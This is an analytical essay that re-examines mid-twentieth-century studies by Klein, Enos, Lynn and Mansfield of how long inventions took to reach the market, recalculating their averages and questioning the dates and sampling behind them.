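| Catalytic cracking | 1925–30 | 1941 | 11+ | 9 |
| Cellophane | 1912 | 1924 | 12 | |
| Crease-resistant fabrics | 1929 | 1932 | 3 | 14 |
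| DDT | 1939 | 1942 | 3 | 3 |
| Hardening of liquid fats | 1902 | 1909 | 7 | 8 |
| Insulin | 1920 | 1925 | 5 | |
| Kodachrome film | 1923 | 1935 | 12 | |
| Methyl methacrylate (Plexiglas) | 1930 | 1936 | 6 | 3 |
| Neoprene | 1925 | 1932 | 7 | |
| Nylon | 1928 | 1939 | 11 | 11 |
| Orlon fiber | 1942 | 1948 | 6 | |
| Penicillin | 1928 | 1944 | 16 | |
| Polyethylene | 1933 | 1944 | 11 | |
| Silicones | 1904 | 1943 | 39 | |
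| Streptomycin | 1939 | 1944 | 5 | 5 |
| Synthetic detergents | 1913 | 1930 | 17 | |
| Polyester fiber (Terylene) | 1941 | 1953 | 12 | 12 |
| Tetraethyl lead | 1921 | 1930 | 9 | |
| Teflon | 1939 | 1945 | 6 | |

If catalytic cracking counts as 11 years, the mean lag is 10.1 years and the median is 8. Eleven of the twenty innovations in Klein's table took less than ten years, although he wrote that fewer than half did. He may have been repeating a statement by Brown based on slightly different dates.

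The error favors the view Klein was defending, James Bright's proposition that innovation usually takes more than ten years and that twenty-five years is not uncommon. In the table, eight of the twenty lags are between ten and twenty-five years, and only one is longer.

The 39-year lag for silicones depends on a doubtful starting date. In the FEE article, Jewkes explains that a British university scientist first produced the compounds and that scientists at an American company were the first to realize they could be useful. The 39 years therefore seem to start from what Kuznets would have called a scientific discovery. Starting from the American scientists' realization would give a shorter lag. The other nineteen lags have a mean of 8.6 years and a median of 7.

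Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, discovered polyethylene by accident during very broad research and then developed it. Klein dates the invention to 1933 in Britain but the commercial success to 1944 in the United States. ICI's own first sales in Britain might well have come earlier, in which case part of the 11 years is the time the plastic took to spread from one country to another. Later, a German research institute and some American companies found ways to make polyethylene at low pressure, which one could reasonably treat as a new invention with its own lag.

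Two tables can also give the same lag but different dates. The table in a textbook chapter, *How Is Science Done?*, gives cellophane a lag of 12 years, as Klein's does. But it dates the idea to 1900 and its realization to 1912, the year Klein gives for the invention.

### When does an innovation count as a success?

Enos measured to the first commercial use or sale, while Klein meant to measure to a normally later date, when a product's gross profits for a year covered its expenses for that year. Klein acknowledged that the histories did not always include this information and that he had estimated some of the dates from the general course of events.

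Enos and Klein gave the same end date for six of the eight innovations that both of them dated. Either all six broke even in the year they went on sale or, more likely, some of Klein's dates of "commercial success" are dates of introduction. Klein's lags should be longer than Enos's, but they average about seven years for the eight innovations, while Enos's average about eight. Most of the difference comes from crease-resistant fabrics. Both men dated the innovation to 1932, but Enos dated the invention to 1918 and Klein to 1929.

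Measuring to the date a product breaks even, when that date is available, can make the estimate much longer. Klein's main example is xerography, the copying process that Chester Carlson invented. Enos counted 13 years for it, from 1937 to 1950. Klein counted from 1934, when Carlson began his work, to 1955–57, when sales first covered costs, a span of more than 20 years. Even then, the product was sold for making printing plates. The office copier Carlson had wanted took about another five years.

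Klein also printed dates for seven products from Monsanto, his own employer. Their lags ranged from 6 to 22 years and averaged 12. Acrilan, an acrylic fiber, took 19 years, from 1943 to 1962, while Orlon, a similar fiber invented a year earlier by his dates, took only 6. Acrilan may have had more trouble, or the two end dates may measure different things. Monsanto could look up when its own product became profitable, whereas Orlon's date came from a published history and may only mark when sales began. If many of the twenty chemical dates also mark first sales, the table understates how long the products took to break even.

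The chemical innovations also seem to have been faster than the others. Klein reports that more than half of 27 electrical and mechanical innovations, again from Brown and the case histories, took more than ten years. Counting the nine slower chemical ones, at least 23 of the 47 innovations took ten years or more.

Klein argued that innovation had not been getting faster, relying mainly on a separate set of nine cases from the Battelle research institute. In his chemical table, however, the eight innovations with invention dates before 1925 had a mean lag of 13.1 years and a median of 10.5, while the twelve later ones had a mean of 8.1 and a median of 6.5. This is weak evidence of acceleration, because an invention from around 1940 could get into the book only if it had succeeded fairly quickly.

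## Enos's thirty-five products and processes

Eleven lags from one industry were too few to test whether lags follow a bell curve, so Enos compiled a second sample of thirty-five products and processes from many industries. They reached the market between 1711, his date for Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, and 1953, his date for the polyester fiber Terylene.

Enos chose them for "ease of access" to their dates. For each one, including nylon, the invention is the earliest conception "in substantially its commercial form" and the innovation is the first commercial application or sale. He took twenty-three pairs of dates from Jewkes and his co-authors, and those for the five eighteenth-century machines from Paul Mantoux's history of the Industrial Revolution. He used the work of W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for television and four radio inventions,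 and journal articles for the safety razor and the fluorescent lamp.

The table below gives his dates, sorted by the length of the lag.

| Product or process | Invention | Innovation | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freon refrigerants | 1930 | 1931 | 1 |
| DDT | 1939 | 1942 | 3 |
| Long-playing record | 1945 | 1948 | 3 |
| Plexiglas | 1929 | 1932 | 3 |
| Shell molding | 1941 | 1944 | 3 |
| Spinning mule | 1779 | 1783 | 4 |
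| Magnetic recording | 1898 | 1903 | 5 |
| Spinning jenny | 1765 | 1770 | 5 |
| Streptomycin | 1939 | 1944 | 5 |
| Ball-point pen | 1938 | 1944 | 6 |
| Power steering | 1925 | 1931 | 6 |
| Self-winding watch | 1922 | 1928 | 6 |
| Steam engine (Newcomen) | 1705 | 1711 | 6 |
| Water frame (spinning machine) | 1767 | 1773 | 6 |
| Titanium reduction | 1937 | 1944 | 7 |
| Triode vacuum tube | 1907 | 1914 | 7 |
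| Hardening of fats | 1901 | 1909 | 8 |
| Radio (oscillator) | 1912 | 1920 | 8 |
| Wireless telegraph | 1889 | 1897 | 8 |
| Wireless telephone | 1900 | 1908 | 8 |
| Safety razor | 1895 | 1904 | 9 |
| Turbo-jet engine (von Ohain) | 1934 | 1944 | 10 |
| Nylon | 1928 | 1939 | 11 |
| Steam engine (Watt) | 1764 | 1775 | 11 |
| Terylene | 1941 | 1953 | 12 |
| Radar | 1922 | 1935 | 13 |
| Xerography | 1937 | 1950 | 13 |
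| Crease-resistant fabrics | 1918 | 1932 | 14 |
| Jet engine (Whittle) | 1929 | 1943 | 14 |
| Television | 1919 | 1941 | 22 |
| Electric precipitation | 1884 | 1909 | 25 |
| Zipper | 1891 | 1918 | 27 |
| Cotton picker | 1889 | 1942 | 53 |
| Gyro-compass | 1852 | 1908 | 56 |
| Fluorescent lamp | 1859 | 1938 | 79 |

### The mean and the typical lag

Enos reported a mean lag of 13.6 years and a standard deviation of 16.3, or 11.6 and 12.3 without the fluorescent lamp. These figures match his dates much better than the figures for oil cracking do. The thirty-five lags add up to 477 years, which gives a mean of 13.6 and a standard deviation of 16.5, or 11.7 and 12.2 without the lamp.

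The median lag is only 8 years. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few very long lags than the ordinary mean, is about 8.8 years. The source of the dates seems to matter little. The twenty-three cases from Jewkes have a mean of 13.2 years and the other twelve have a mean of 14.4, and both groups have a median of 8.

| Lag (years) | Cases | Years in total | Share of all years |
|---|---|---|---|
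| Under 5 | 6 | 17 | 3.6% |
| 5–9 | 15 | 100 | 21.0% |
| 10–14 | 8 | 98 | 20.5% |
| 15–29 | 3 | 74 | 15.5% |
| 30–49 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 50–79 | 3 | 188 | 39.4% |

The mean of 13.6 years is correct, but it is a poor guess for any one of these innovations. Twenty-one of the thirty-five took less than ten years, and twenty-seven took less than the mean. Only eight fall within the popular range of ten to fifteen years. The lamp, the gyro-compass and the cotton picker account for 39 percent of all the years counted, and the other thirty-two cases have a mean of 9.0 years.

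Enos called his mean and standard deviation "an unlikely pair of statistics" for a sample from a normal distribution. A normal distribution with those values would put about a fifth of the lags below zero and would produce a lag of 79 years only about once in 30,000 cases.

The lags in this sample also vary too much to fit his theory of many independent steps. Their standard deviation is 1.2 times the mean, which is more than even one very unpredictable step would produce. The oil-cracking lags varied about as much as three such steps would.

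A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve, fits better. Enos mentioned this distribution only for the chance that an innovation succeeds. If it held for the lags, about two-thirds of them would fall between 3.6 and 21 years, and twenty-four of the thirty-five do. However, there should be only about one lag of fifty years or more, and Enos has three.

In a distribution like this, the longer an invention has gone unsold, the longer its remaining wait is likely to be. Six of the inventions were still unsold after fifteen years, and they took another 29 years on average to reach the market. The average wait for all the inventions, measured from the time of invention, was less than half that. However, six cases are very few, and the three longest lags all have doubtful starting dates.

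### When did someone invent the fluorescent lamp?

In a fluorescent lamp, an electric current passes through low-pressure mercury vapor and produces ultraviolet light. A powder on the inside of the glass tube converts this to visible light. Enos credited the invention to the French physicist Edmond Becquerel in 1859 and the innovation to General Electric and Westinghouse in 1938.

He cited a 1943 article by Maclaurin and Arthur Bright, who was then studying the lamp industry, for those dates. Bright reused some of the article in *The Electric-Lamp Industry* (1949) and gave a more detailed account. Becquerel put luminescent solids into a discharge tube, a sealed glass tube in which a thin gas glows when a current passes through it. He also suggested coating the inside of the glass with a thin layer of powder, as manufacturers later did.

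Becquerel arguably had the fluorescent lamp "in substantially its commercial form." Infoplease's *The Fluorescent Lamp* calls the tubes he described in 1867 basically similar to modern ones, and Enos's rule requires a conception, which need not work well. But Becquerel's lamp was very inefficient and soon burned out, and according to Florida State University's *Alexandre Edmond Becquerel (1820-1891)*, he never managed to produce a commercial light.

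More importantly, he lacked an essential part of the commercial lamp's design. Bright thought the main obstacle was finding a discharge tube that would run safely and easily on an ordinary 120-volt circuit. Thomas Edison applied for a patent on a different kind of fluorescent lamp in 1896, but it was too inefficient to sell. By 1912 W. S. Andrews of General Electric had a working model that resembled the later lamp, though it used unheated electrodes and gave little light for its power.

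In 1926 three engineers in Berlin, Friedrich Meyer, Hans Spanner and Edmund Germer, applied for a patent on a low-voltage lamp with mercury vapor, an inert gas and heated electrodes. They thought adding fluorescent materials would make it useful for advertising. Bright called their lamp the first low-voltage device suitable for a fluorescent lamp, and judged that all the major features of the eventual product were known by 1927.

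| Starting point | Year | Lag to 1938 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Becquerel's tube | 1859 | 79 |
| Edison's patent application | 1896 | 42 |
| Andrews's working model | 1912 | 26 |
| Meyer, Spanner and Germer's patent application | 1926 | 12 |
| General Electric's serious development work | 1935 | 3 |

The 1926 date fits Enos's definition best. General Electric wanted a standard lamp that customers could easily replace and run at low voltage, and Becquerel's tube was far from meeting those requirements. The lag would then be 12 years, which is shorter than the mean, even though Enos's longer figure for the lamp raised that mean considerably.

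Even those 12 years included little development work. The Berlin engineers' employer apparently made no effort to sell their lamp. Lamp makers were mostly satisfied with incandescent bulbs for general lighting, and Bright blamed the slow progress on the lack of a strong incentive to replace them. Around 1926, General Electric researchers tried a fluorescent coating in a tube of neon and mercury vapor, but they used such a strong current that the neon's red glow overwhelmed the coating's green light. They gave up, though a weaker current would have worked better.

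Late in 1934 the physicist Arthur Compton, a consultant for General Electric, wrote from Europe that fluorescent lighting was the lighting of the future. The company soon assigned an engineer to work on it and within six weeks had a lamp more efficient than any earlier one of its type. General Electric spent $170,200 on development through 1938.

The end date is less doubtful. According to National MagLab's *fluorescent lamps 1934*, General Electric completed its design in 1934, and a separate British company with nearly the same name released fluorescent bulbs that year. Bright's account of the American lamp is more convincing, because he interviewed the manager in charge and his annual figures show that General Electric spent only $200 on the lamp in 1934. He also describes a British lamp from about that time in which the fluorescent powder only corrected the color of a mercury lamp. This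 may be the product National MagLab is referring to.

### The other two long lags

Enos dated the gyro-compass from 1852, crediting the French scientist Léon Foucault. A gyroscope is a spinning wheel mounted so that its axis can turn. Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman (1969) explain that Foucault used one to demonstrate the rotation of the earth. He also showed that if one of the gyroscope's directions of movement is restricted, its axis points to the geographical North Pole and returns there if disturbed. The gyro-compass relies on this effect, which Jewkes and colleagues call a discovery.

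Discovering how gyroscopes behave is not obviously the same as inventing a compass "in substantially its commercial form". There was also less reason to build a gyrocompass in 1852. Navigators can correct a magnetic compass for a ship's iron but not for its electrical equipment, and electrical interference is worst on warships and submarines. Much of the 56-year lag may therefore have passed before ships needed a gyrocompass.

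The cotton picker has a similar problem, since Angus Campbell's 1889 machine lacked the wet spindle that John Rust thought of in 1927. Enos thus measured the three longest lags from work that arguably fails his own test.

| Dates used | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enos's dates | 13.6 | 16.5 | 8 |
| Lamp from 1926 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 8 |
| Lamp from 1926 and cotton picker from 1927 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 8 |

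Changing two of the thirty-five invention dates lowers the mean by three years and the standard deviation by two-fifths. A later date for the gyro-compass would lower both further. The median stays at 8 years because it is the middle lag, which does not depend on exactly how long the longest lags are. It would change if many of the shorter lags were wrong in the same direction.

### Comparing industries

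Enos warned that mixing industries and periods could bias his results, because the type of industry, its stage of development and the size of its market may affect the lag. Looking "casually at the data", he thought mechanical innovations had been quickest, chemical and pharmaceutical ones next and electronic ones slowest. He did not say which cases he put in each class, but one can sort them roughly as follows.

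| Group | Cases | Mean lag | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 14 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| Chemical, pharmaceutical and metallurgical | 10 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Electrical and electronic | 11 | 17.4 | 8 |

Sorted this way, the chemical group was quickest. The mechanical group still has a mean of 9.2 without the cotton picker and the gyro-compass. The electrical group has the highest mean mainly because of the fluorescent lamp, without which its mean is 11.2. None of these rankings is secure, because the groups are small and their medians are close together.

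Enos also thought that the lag was shorter when the inventor tried to bring the product to market than when he only revealed the general idea. In five cases the innovating firm carries the inventor's name: the safety razor, the spinning jenny, Watt's steam engine, power steering and the self-winding watch. The mean lag for these five is 7.4 years and the median is 6 years, compared with 14.7 and 8 years for the rest.

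An inventor who runs the business may well get the product out sooner, but the way Enos dated inventions could also make the interval shorter in these cases. Foucault and Becquerel revealed general ideas long before anyone had the commercial form. Someone who starts a firm to sell his invention probably already has something close to a finished product.

Enos was right that lags in oil refining varied less, by standard deviation, than those in industry as a whole, despite the slip in his comparison of "13.6 vs. 16.3" years. But the middle half of the lags in each sample runs from about 5 to about 13 years, so refining had less variation mainly because it had no lags of fifty years.

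Which sample was quicker depends on the average used. The eleven refining inventions had a shorter mean interval than the thirty-five others (10.5 years against 13.6) but a longer median interval (11 years against 8).

### Which inventions could get into the sample

The lags also differ greatly by period. The mean is 6.4 years for the five eighteenth-century inventions, 30 for the nine from 1852 to 1900, and 8.3 for the twenty-one later ones. These differences may not mean that innovation slowed down in the nineteenth century and then sped up in the twentieth.

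The selection of cases could explain most of this. An invention from the 1850s could hardly qualify for Jewkes's list unless it had taken decades to reach the market, while the most recent ones had to reach it quickly. Enos's eighteenth-century cases come from a history of the Industrial Revolution, where an invention that lay unused until 1900 would not appear.

The Second World War also has a large influence. Nine of the thirty-five innovations date from 1941 to 1944, including both jet engines, DDT and streptomycin. Enos lists the U.S. Bureau of Mines, a government agency, as the innovator for titanium, so titanium's "first commercial application" was not an ordinary sale by a firm. Wartime demand probably shortened some of these lags, but the war could also cause delay. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* reports that restrictions on steel kept International Harvester from starting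 production of the cotton picker it had built in 1942.

Many of the cases are also related. The sample includes three spinning machines, two steam engines, two jet engines and four early radio inventions. The three spinning machines all reached the market between 1770 and 1783 and served the same growing industry, so their lags of 4, 5 and 6 years are weaker evidence than three unrelated cases would be.

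The biggest omission from Enos's table is failed inventions. According to Living History Farm, inventors took out more than 1,800 patents on ways of harvesting cotton in the century after 1850, and none succeeded before International Harvester's machine. Enos's table has one row for all of this work. It lists 53 years, which is how long the successful line of development took by his dates, but it doesn't show how likely a new cotton picker in 1900 was to succeed at all.

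## Lynn's twenty major innovations

Frank Lynn's *An investigation of the rate of development and diffusion of technology* (1966) covered twenty major innovations. Its results are harder to check than those of Enos, who printed his dates, so a reader who doubts one can change it and recalculate the average. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which had ordered Lynn's study, put it in an appendix and summarized it in its main report with one short table of averages. The table does not name the innovations or give their dates.

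The summary also gives no criteria for Lynn's choice of cases, except that they were "major" and that their commercial development began between 1885 and 1950. Librarians filed his study under electronics, plastics, aluminum, titanium, magnesium, food, pharmaceuticals, communications, transport and automation, which suggests the fields he covered. All twenty innovations reached the market, so this sample, too, leaves out inventions that never did.

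### Incubation and commercial development

Lynn divided the lag into two stages. The first, the incubation period, runs from "basic discovery and establishment of technical feasibility" to the start of commercial development. The second, commercial development, begins when someone recognizes the commercial potential and commits money to a reasonably well-defined commercial goal, and ends when the product or process comes onto the market.

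The Commission's table gives the mean length of each stage in years. It sorts the same twenty innovations in three different ways.

| Group | Incubation period | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the innovation appeared** | | | |
| Early twentieth century, 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Interwar years and Second World War, 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Post-war years, 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
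| **Who the product was for** | | | |
| Consumers | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Industry | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| **Who paid for development** | | | |
| Private firms | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| The federal government | 12 | 7 | 19 |

Commercial development takes between five and eight years in every row. Nearly all the variation is in the incubation period, which ranges from 9 to 30 years. The total fell by 23 years between the early twentieth century and the post-war period, and shorter incubation accounts for 21 of them.

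According to the Commission, Lynn concluded that every step in the process had accelerated. His averages don't quite support that, because commercial development took a year longer in 1920–44 than before and shortened only after 1945. With so few cases, a change of one or two years means little.

The incubation period is also the stage with the least certain dates. Discovery and proof of feasibility can be decades apart, but Lynn's definition includes both in its starting point. Klein reproduced a more detailed scheme by James Bright, which treats the original discovery, the design concept, the laboratory experiment that confirms the principle, and the first working model of the product as separate stages. Lynn's incubation period could reasonably start at any of the first three.

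The length of the fluorescent lamp's incubation period depends heavily on which event marks its start. General Electric began serious development in 1935 and sold the lamp in 1938, so commercial development took 3 years. The incubation period, which ended in 1935, lasted 76 years if it started with Becquerel's tube of 1859, 23 years if it started with Andrews's working model of 1912, and 9 years if it started with the Berlin patent application of 1926.

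The boundary between the stages can be unclear too. Commercial development of the cotton picker took well over a decade if it began when International Harvester first paid for experiments in the 1920s, but only two years if it began with Clarence Hagen's redesign in 1940. The choice of starting point changes the length of each stage but not the total lag.

Still, the division is useful because it separates two kinds of delay. During incubation, an idea may be held up because it needs better materials or a market, or because no one has noticed it. Once a firm has committed money, the remaining delay comes mostly from engineering and preparing for production. In Lynn's figures, this second delay was about the same for consumer and industrial products, and for privately and federally funded ones.

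### The average over all twenty

The table has no row for the whole sample, but if each innovation was either consumer or industrial, the overall mean must be between 20 and 34 years. It equals 20*c* + 34(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of consumer innovations.

The same reasoning applies to funding. If *f* is the share of innovations with federal funding, the overall mean is 19*f* + 31(1 − *f*), which must be between 19 and 31 years. Both ranges apply to the same twenty innovations, so the mean for the whole sample lies between 20 and 31 years. Rounding in the table could move either limit by half a year.

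The mean could be near the lower limit only if almost all the innovations were consumer products and almost all the development money was federal, an odd combination. If private industry paid for at least half of the innovations, the mean is at least 25 years. It would also be about 25 years if the three periods had roughly equal numbers of cases.

Lynn's study doesn't support ten to fifteen years as a general average. Only the post-war group, with an average of 14 years, falls in that range. The averages for the other six groups run from 19 to 37 years. The post-war figure happens to match the 14 years that the Commission attributed to Edwin Mansfield, which may have made the two studies seem to agree more than they do.

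The Commission also called the means the "typical" times, although Enos's thirty-five lags had a mean of 13.6 years and a median of 8. The table doesn't give Lynn's individual lags, so it can't show whether his means are similarly misleading.

### Markets and money

Industrial innovations took 1.7 times as long as consumer ones. The whole gap comes from incubation, since consumer products spent a year longer in commercial development. One possible reason is that firms noticed the sales potential of consumer products sooner. Another is that the industrial group included more materials and processes that came from old scientific discoveries. Titanium, for example, would have a long incubation period if Lynn counted from early laboratory work on the metal rather than from a practical way to produce it.

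Federally funded innovations took 19 years in total, and those funded by private industry took 31. Commercial development took 7 years in both groups, so the whole difference came from the wait before anyone paid for development. Federal funding may not have caused that shorter wait, so these figures don't show that government money made innovation faster.

The difference could come entirely from when the innovations appeared, with funding having no effect of its own. Federal spending on research and development grew enormously during and after the Second World War, so most of the federally funded cases probably came from the later periods. If half of them came from 1920–44 and half from 1945–64, and each took the average time for its period, their mean would be (24 + 14) ÷ 2, or exactly 19 years. Privately funded innovations split evenly between the two earlier periods would average 30.5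 years, close to the 31 in the table.

The reverse explanation, that funding and product type account for the differences between periods, is weaker. If the lag depended only on the source of funding, every period's mean would fall between 19 and 31 years, but the mean is 37 years for the early twentieth century and 14 for the post-war period. Product type alone can't explain those means either, because it allows only a range from 20 to 34 years. The two factors together might, perhaps because most of the early innovations were privately funded and industrial, and most of the later ones were federally funded or for consumers.

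Government money can speed up a project the government urgently wants. Klein cites the atomic bomb, which the United States took over soon after the initial theory and pursued through several approaches at once on a massive scale. Civilian nuclear power built on that work but, by his account, still took more than 20 years to become commercial. The urgency and the number of parallel attempts probably mattered more than the source of the money.

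### Why recent inventions can look fast

Even a fall as large as this, from 37 years to 14, may not be evidence of acceleration. The slow inventions of a recent period have not yet reached the market when the researcher collects the sample, so the measured time can fall even when nothing has changed.

Suppose that every year inventors make one invention that takes 5 years to reach the market and another that takes 25, so the true mean lag is 15 years. At the end of 1964, a researcher looks for inventions made in the previous twenty years that are already on sale. The fast inventions from 1945 to 1959 qualify, but even the slow invention from 1945 won't reach the market until 1970. The researcher therefore finds fifteen inventions, all with lags of 5 years.

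| Date of invention | Fast inventions on sale by 1964 | Slow inventions on sale by 1964 | Mean lag the researcher finds | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–24 | 20 | 20 | 15.0 | 15 |
| 1925–44 | 20 | 15 | 13.6 | 15 |
| 1945–64 | 15 | 0 | 5.0 | 15 |

The lag appears to fall by two-thirds, with most of the fall in the latest period. Collecting more inventions would not correct this, because the missing ones are all slow to reach the market. The researcher would have to wait until 1989 to count everything invented by 1964, or estimate the missing lags from the number of inventions still unsold.

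This bias depends on sorting inventions by when they were made. If the researcher instead takes everything that reached the market from 1945 to 1964, the sample includes twenty fast inventions made from 1940 to 1959 and twenty slow ones made from 1920 to 1939, and their mean lag is the correct 15 years.

If the dates in the table's notes are right, Lynn must have sorted his innovations by an event later than discovery, most likely the start of commercial development. Commercial development of all twenty had begun by 1950, so a discovery made in 1945 or later could have had an incubation period of at most five years, but the mean for the post-war group is nine.

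In that case, the incubation periods in the post-war group are complete. The sample could include an innovation that entered development in 1948 whether the discovery behind it was made in 1940 or in 1840. Unfinished cases can bias only the figures for commercial development, which the post-war innovations had roughly fourteen to twenty years to complete before Lynn's study. A few very slow projects may be missing. For example, if the post-war group had six innovations averaging 5 years in development and left out a seventh that needed 25, the true mean for that stage would be about 8 years. The total would then be about 17 years instead of 14, still well below the 24 for 1920–44.

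The obvious objection to Lynn's trend therefore explains little of it. But sorting by a later event creates a different problem when the number of discoveries is growing. In the imaginary example, suppose inventors had made twice as many inventions a year from 1940 on as before. The market of 1945–64 would then receive forty fast inventions and twenty slow ones. The mean lag would fall by more than three years, to (2 × 5 + 25) ÷ 3, or 11.7 years, even though each kind of invention still took as long as before.

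Something like this may well have happened. The Commission cited higher spending on research and development as one reason for recent achievements in science and engineering. More research produces more discoveries, and those with short incubation periods reach the market first. New fields have a similar effect, since an innovation in a twenty-year-old field can't have had a forty-year incubation period.

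The post-war average measures how far back the origins of that period's innovations lay. Someone estimating the prospects of a new discovery needs to know how long the discoveries of that period would wait for commercial use. Lynn's sample could not provide that figure, because a discovery from 1950 that no firm had taken up by 1964 is missing from the table.

### Was the early twentieth century really so slow?

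Lynn's twenty innovations are spread over three periods, an average of fewer than seven in each, so one case can change a group's mean considerably. For example, if six innovations had lags of 14 years and a seventh had a lag of 79, their mean would be 23 years, almost the same as Lynn's figure for 1920–44. Enos gives a lag of 79 years for the fluorescent lamp, which reached the market in that period. Whether or not Lynn included the lamp, a single case like it could account for nearly all of the difference between the interwar and post-war groups.

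Enos's broader sample provides a rough comparison, since thirty of his thirty-five innovations reached the market after 1885. The table sorts those thirty into Lynn's periods by date of first commercial use.

| Reached the market | Cases | Mean lag | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 9 | 17.0 | 8 |
| 1920–44 | 18 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| 1945–64 | 3 | 9.3 | 12 |

The mean interval in Enos's data falls from period to period, as in Lynn's study, but the median doesn't. The post-war group contains only the long-playing record, xerography and Terylene, so its figures are nearly useless. The median hardly changes between the two earlier groups, which make a better comparison. The higher mean for 1885–1919 comes largely from the gyro-compass, which Enos arguably dated too early.

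An older study found much longer lags for the same years. In 1937, the sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan contributed a chapter on predicting inventions to a federal report about the social effects of new technology. He found a median of 33 years from conception to commercial success for nineteen inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913, according to James Bright's review in *Technological Innovation* (Kelly, Kranzberg and colleagues, 1975).

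Gilfillan's median is close to Lynn's mean of 37 years for 1885–1919, and a median is much less sensitive to a few extreme cases. This makes it more likely that long lags were common among the early innovations in Lynn's sample. Unfinished cases can't explain Gilfillan's figure, because he, like Lynn, selected inventions by their date of introduction.

Gilfillan's median is about four times the 8-year median for Enos's nine innovations from almost the same period. A few outliers can't explain a gap between two medians, so it must come from which inventions the two men chose or how they dated them. Enos's rule was meant to exclude very early ideas, and he included modest products like the safety razor. Counting from the first idea or from a basic discovery would give a much longer lag for many of the same products. "Commercial success" may also come years after a first sale.

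If Lynn and Gilfillan both counted from very early events, their agreement shows only that the scientific origins of innovations around 1900 were often decades old. The time from a workable design to the first sale could still have been short. Lynn's figure of 7 years for commercial development in that period is consistent with this.

The Commission compared Lynn's trend with productivity growth. Output per hour worked in the private economy had risen by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding agriculture, the growth rate rose less, from 2 to 2.5 percent a year. The Commission considered Lynn's shorter lags "quite consistent" with these figures.

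They are consistent, but productivity is weak evidence about the lag. The earlier period included the Depression, and as the Commission acknowledged, output per hour also depends on workers' education and health and on the equipment they use. If the same number of inventions begins each year, the same number will eventually reach the market each year whether they take 10 years or 40. A fall in the lag brings inventions already under way to market sooner, which could raise growth for a time, but a permanently short lag does not by itself mean faster growth.

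The Commission called Lynn's sample "limited" and warned that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive", but in the same sentence it wrote that there was "certainly evidence" of faster technological development. It later used a 14-year lag in its forecast for the next decade. The Commission thus treated the post-war mean as though it came from a large sample, but the mean probably rests on a handful of innovations that had entered development by 1950.

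## Mansfield's fourteen years

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress also used a study by the economist Edwin Mansfield in its chapter on the pace of change. According to the Commission, Mansfield surveyed twelve important innovations in four industries and calculated an average lag of about 14 years between invention and innovation. Another 1 to 15 years passed before half the firms in an industry had imitated the innovator.

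The Commission used the same number in its own forecast, writing that major discoveries "may wait as long as 14 years" before anyone uses them commercially even on a small scale, and perhaps another 5 before they have a large effect on the economy. This wording makes an average read like an upper limit. Enos's thirty-five products and processes had a mean lag of 13.6 years, but six of them took between 22 and 79 years.

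The Commission thought it safe to conclude that most discoveries that would matter economically in the next decade were already in "a readily identifiable stage of commercial development". A 14-year lag implies only that those inventions already existed. The claim that they were already in commercial development fits better with Lynn's postwar average of 5 years for that stage. If an innovation then took another 5 years to spread, it would have had to be in development by about 1966 to matter by 1976. But both figures are rough averages, and a product that developed or spread unusually fast could start later and still matter by 1976.

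### The twelve innovations

The Commission printed a chart of how the twelve innovations spread, taken from a 1961 paper by Mansfield for the National Science Foundation. The innovations fall into four industries.

| Industry | Innovations |
|---|---|
| Coal mining | Shuttle car, trackless mobile loader, continuous mining machine |
| Steel | Byproduct coke oven, continuous wide-strip mill, continuous annealing |
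| Brewing | Pallet-loading machine, tin container, high-speed bottle filler |
| Railroads | Diesel locomotive, centralized traffic control, car retarder |

Most of these are equipment that a firm buys to produce something else. A shuttle car, for example, carries coal away from where miners cut it, and a car retarder slows freight cars as they roll through a sorting yard. "Tin container" refers to the beer can.

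Each curve in the chart starts in the year when a firm first introduced the innovation, on whatever scale. That date is enough for a study of imitation, but it marks only the end of the lag between invention and first use. To calculate an average lag, Mansfield would also have needed the dates of the twelve inventions, and some of them would have been hard to choose. People had kept food in cans for more than a century before brewers sold beer in them. The invention of the diesel locomotive could date from Rudolf Diesel's engine or from the first workable design for a locomotive that used one.

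### Is the figure Enos's?

The 14 years may well be Enos's 13.6, rounded. Mansfield's study for the Commission, *Technological Change: Measurement, Determinants, and Diffusion* (1966), takes up forty pages of an appendix volume. A survey with such a broad title would naturally report other economists' results, and Enos had published his four years earlier. Someone summarizing the study in a few sentences could easily have mistaken Enos's average for that of Mansfield's twelve innovations.

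The Commission's wording also points to Enos. It describes the 14 years as the lag between "invention and innovation", Enos's terms, whereas its account of Lynn's work mostly refers to technical discoveries and their commercial application. The Commission might have confused the two studies, since Lynn's post-war total was also 14 years, but that seems less likely because it discusses them in separate paragraphs.

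Mansfield's later chapter on the economics of innovation, in the 1975 review by Kelly and colleagues, provides a little more evidence. When he discussed how long the whole process takes, he gave no average of his own and cited Lynn for the claim that it had become much faster since the Second World War. If he had calculated a lag for twelve innovations, this would have been an obvious place to mention it, although a short survey omits a lot.

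None of this proves that the figure came from Enos. A list of invention dates for the twelve innovations would show that it was Mansfield's own. That list would most likely be in the 1966 study or in one of the companion books he published in 1968, *Industrial research and technological innovation, an econometric analysis* and *The Economics of Technological Change*. The Commission's report gives neither the dates nor the individual lags, so its 14 years should not count as independent confirmation of Enos's figure.

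If Enos is the source, the Commission's sentence is also misleading about the twelve innovations, which include beer cans and mining machines. It applies to them an average that depends heavily on the fluorescent lamp, the gyro-compass and the cotton picker.

### How quickly firms imitated each other

Mansfield's work on imitation is not open to the same doubt. In *Technical change and the rate of imitation*, Mansfield (1961) asked why some new techniques spread from firm to firm much faster than others. Metcalfe's summary of the result in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, which gives the same number of innovations and industries, is that it took 5 to 10 years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation, with wide variation.

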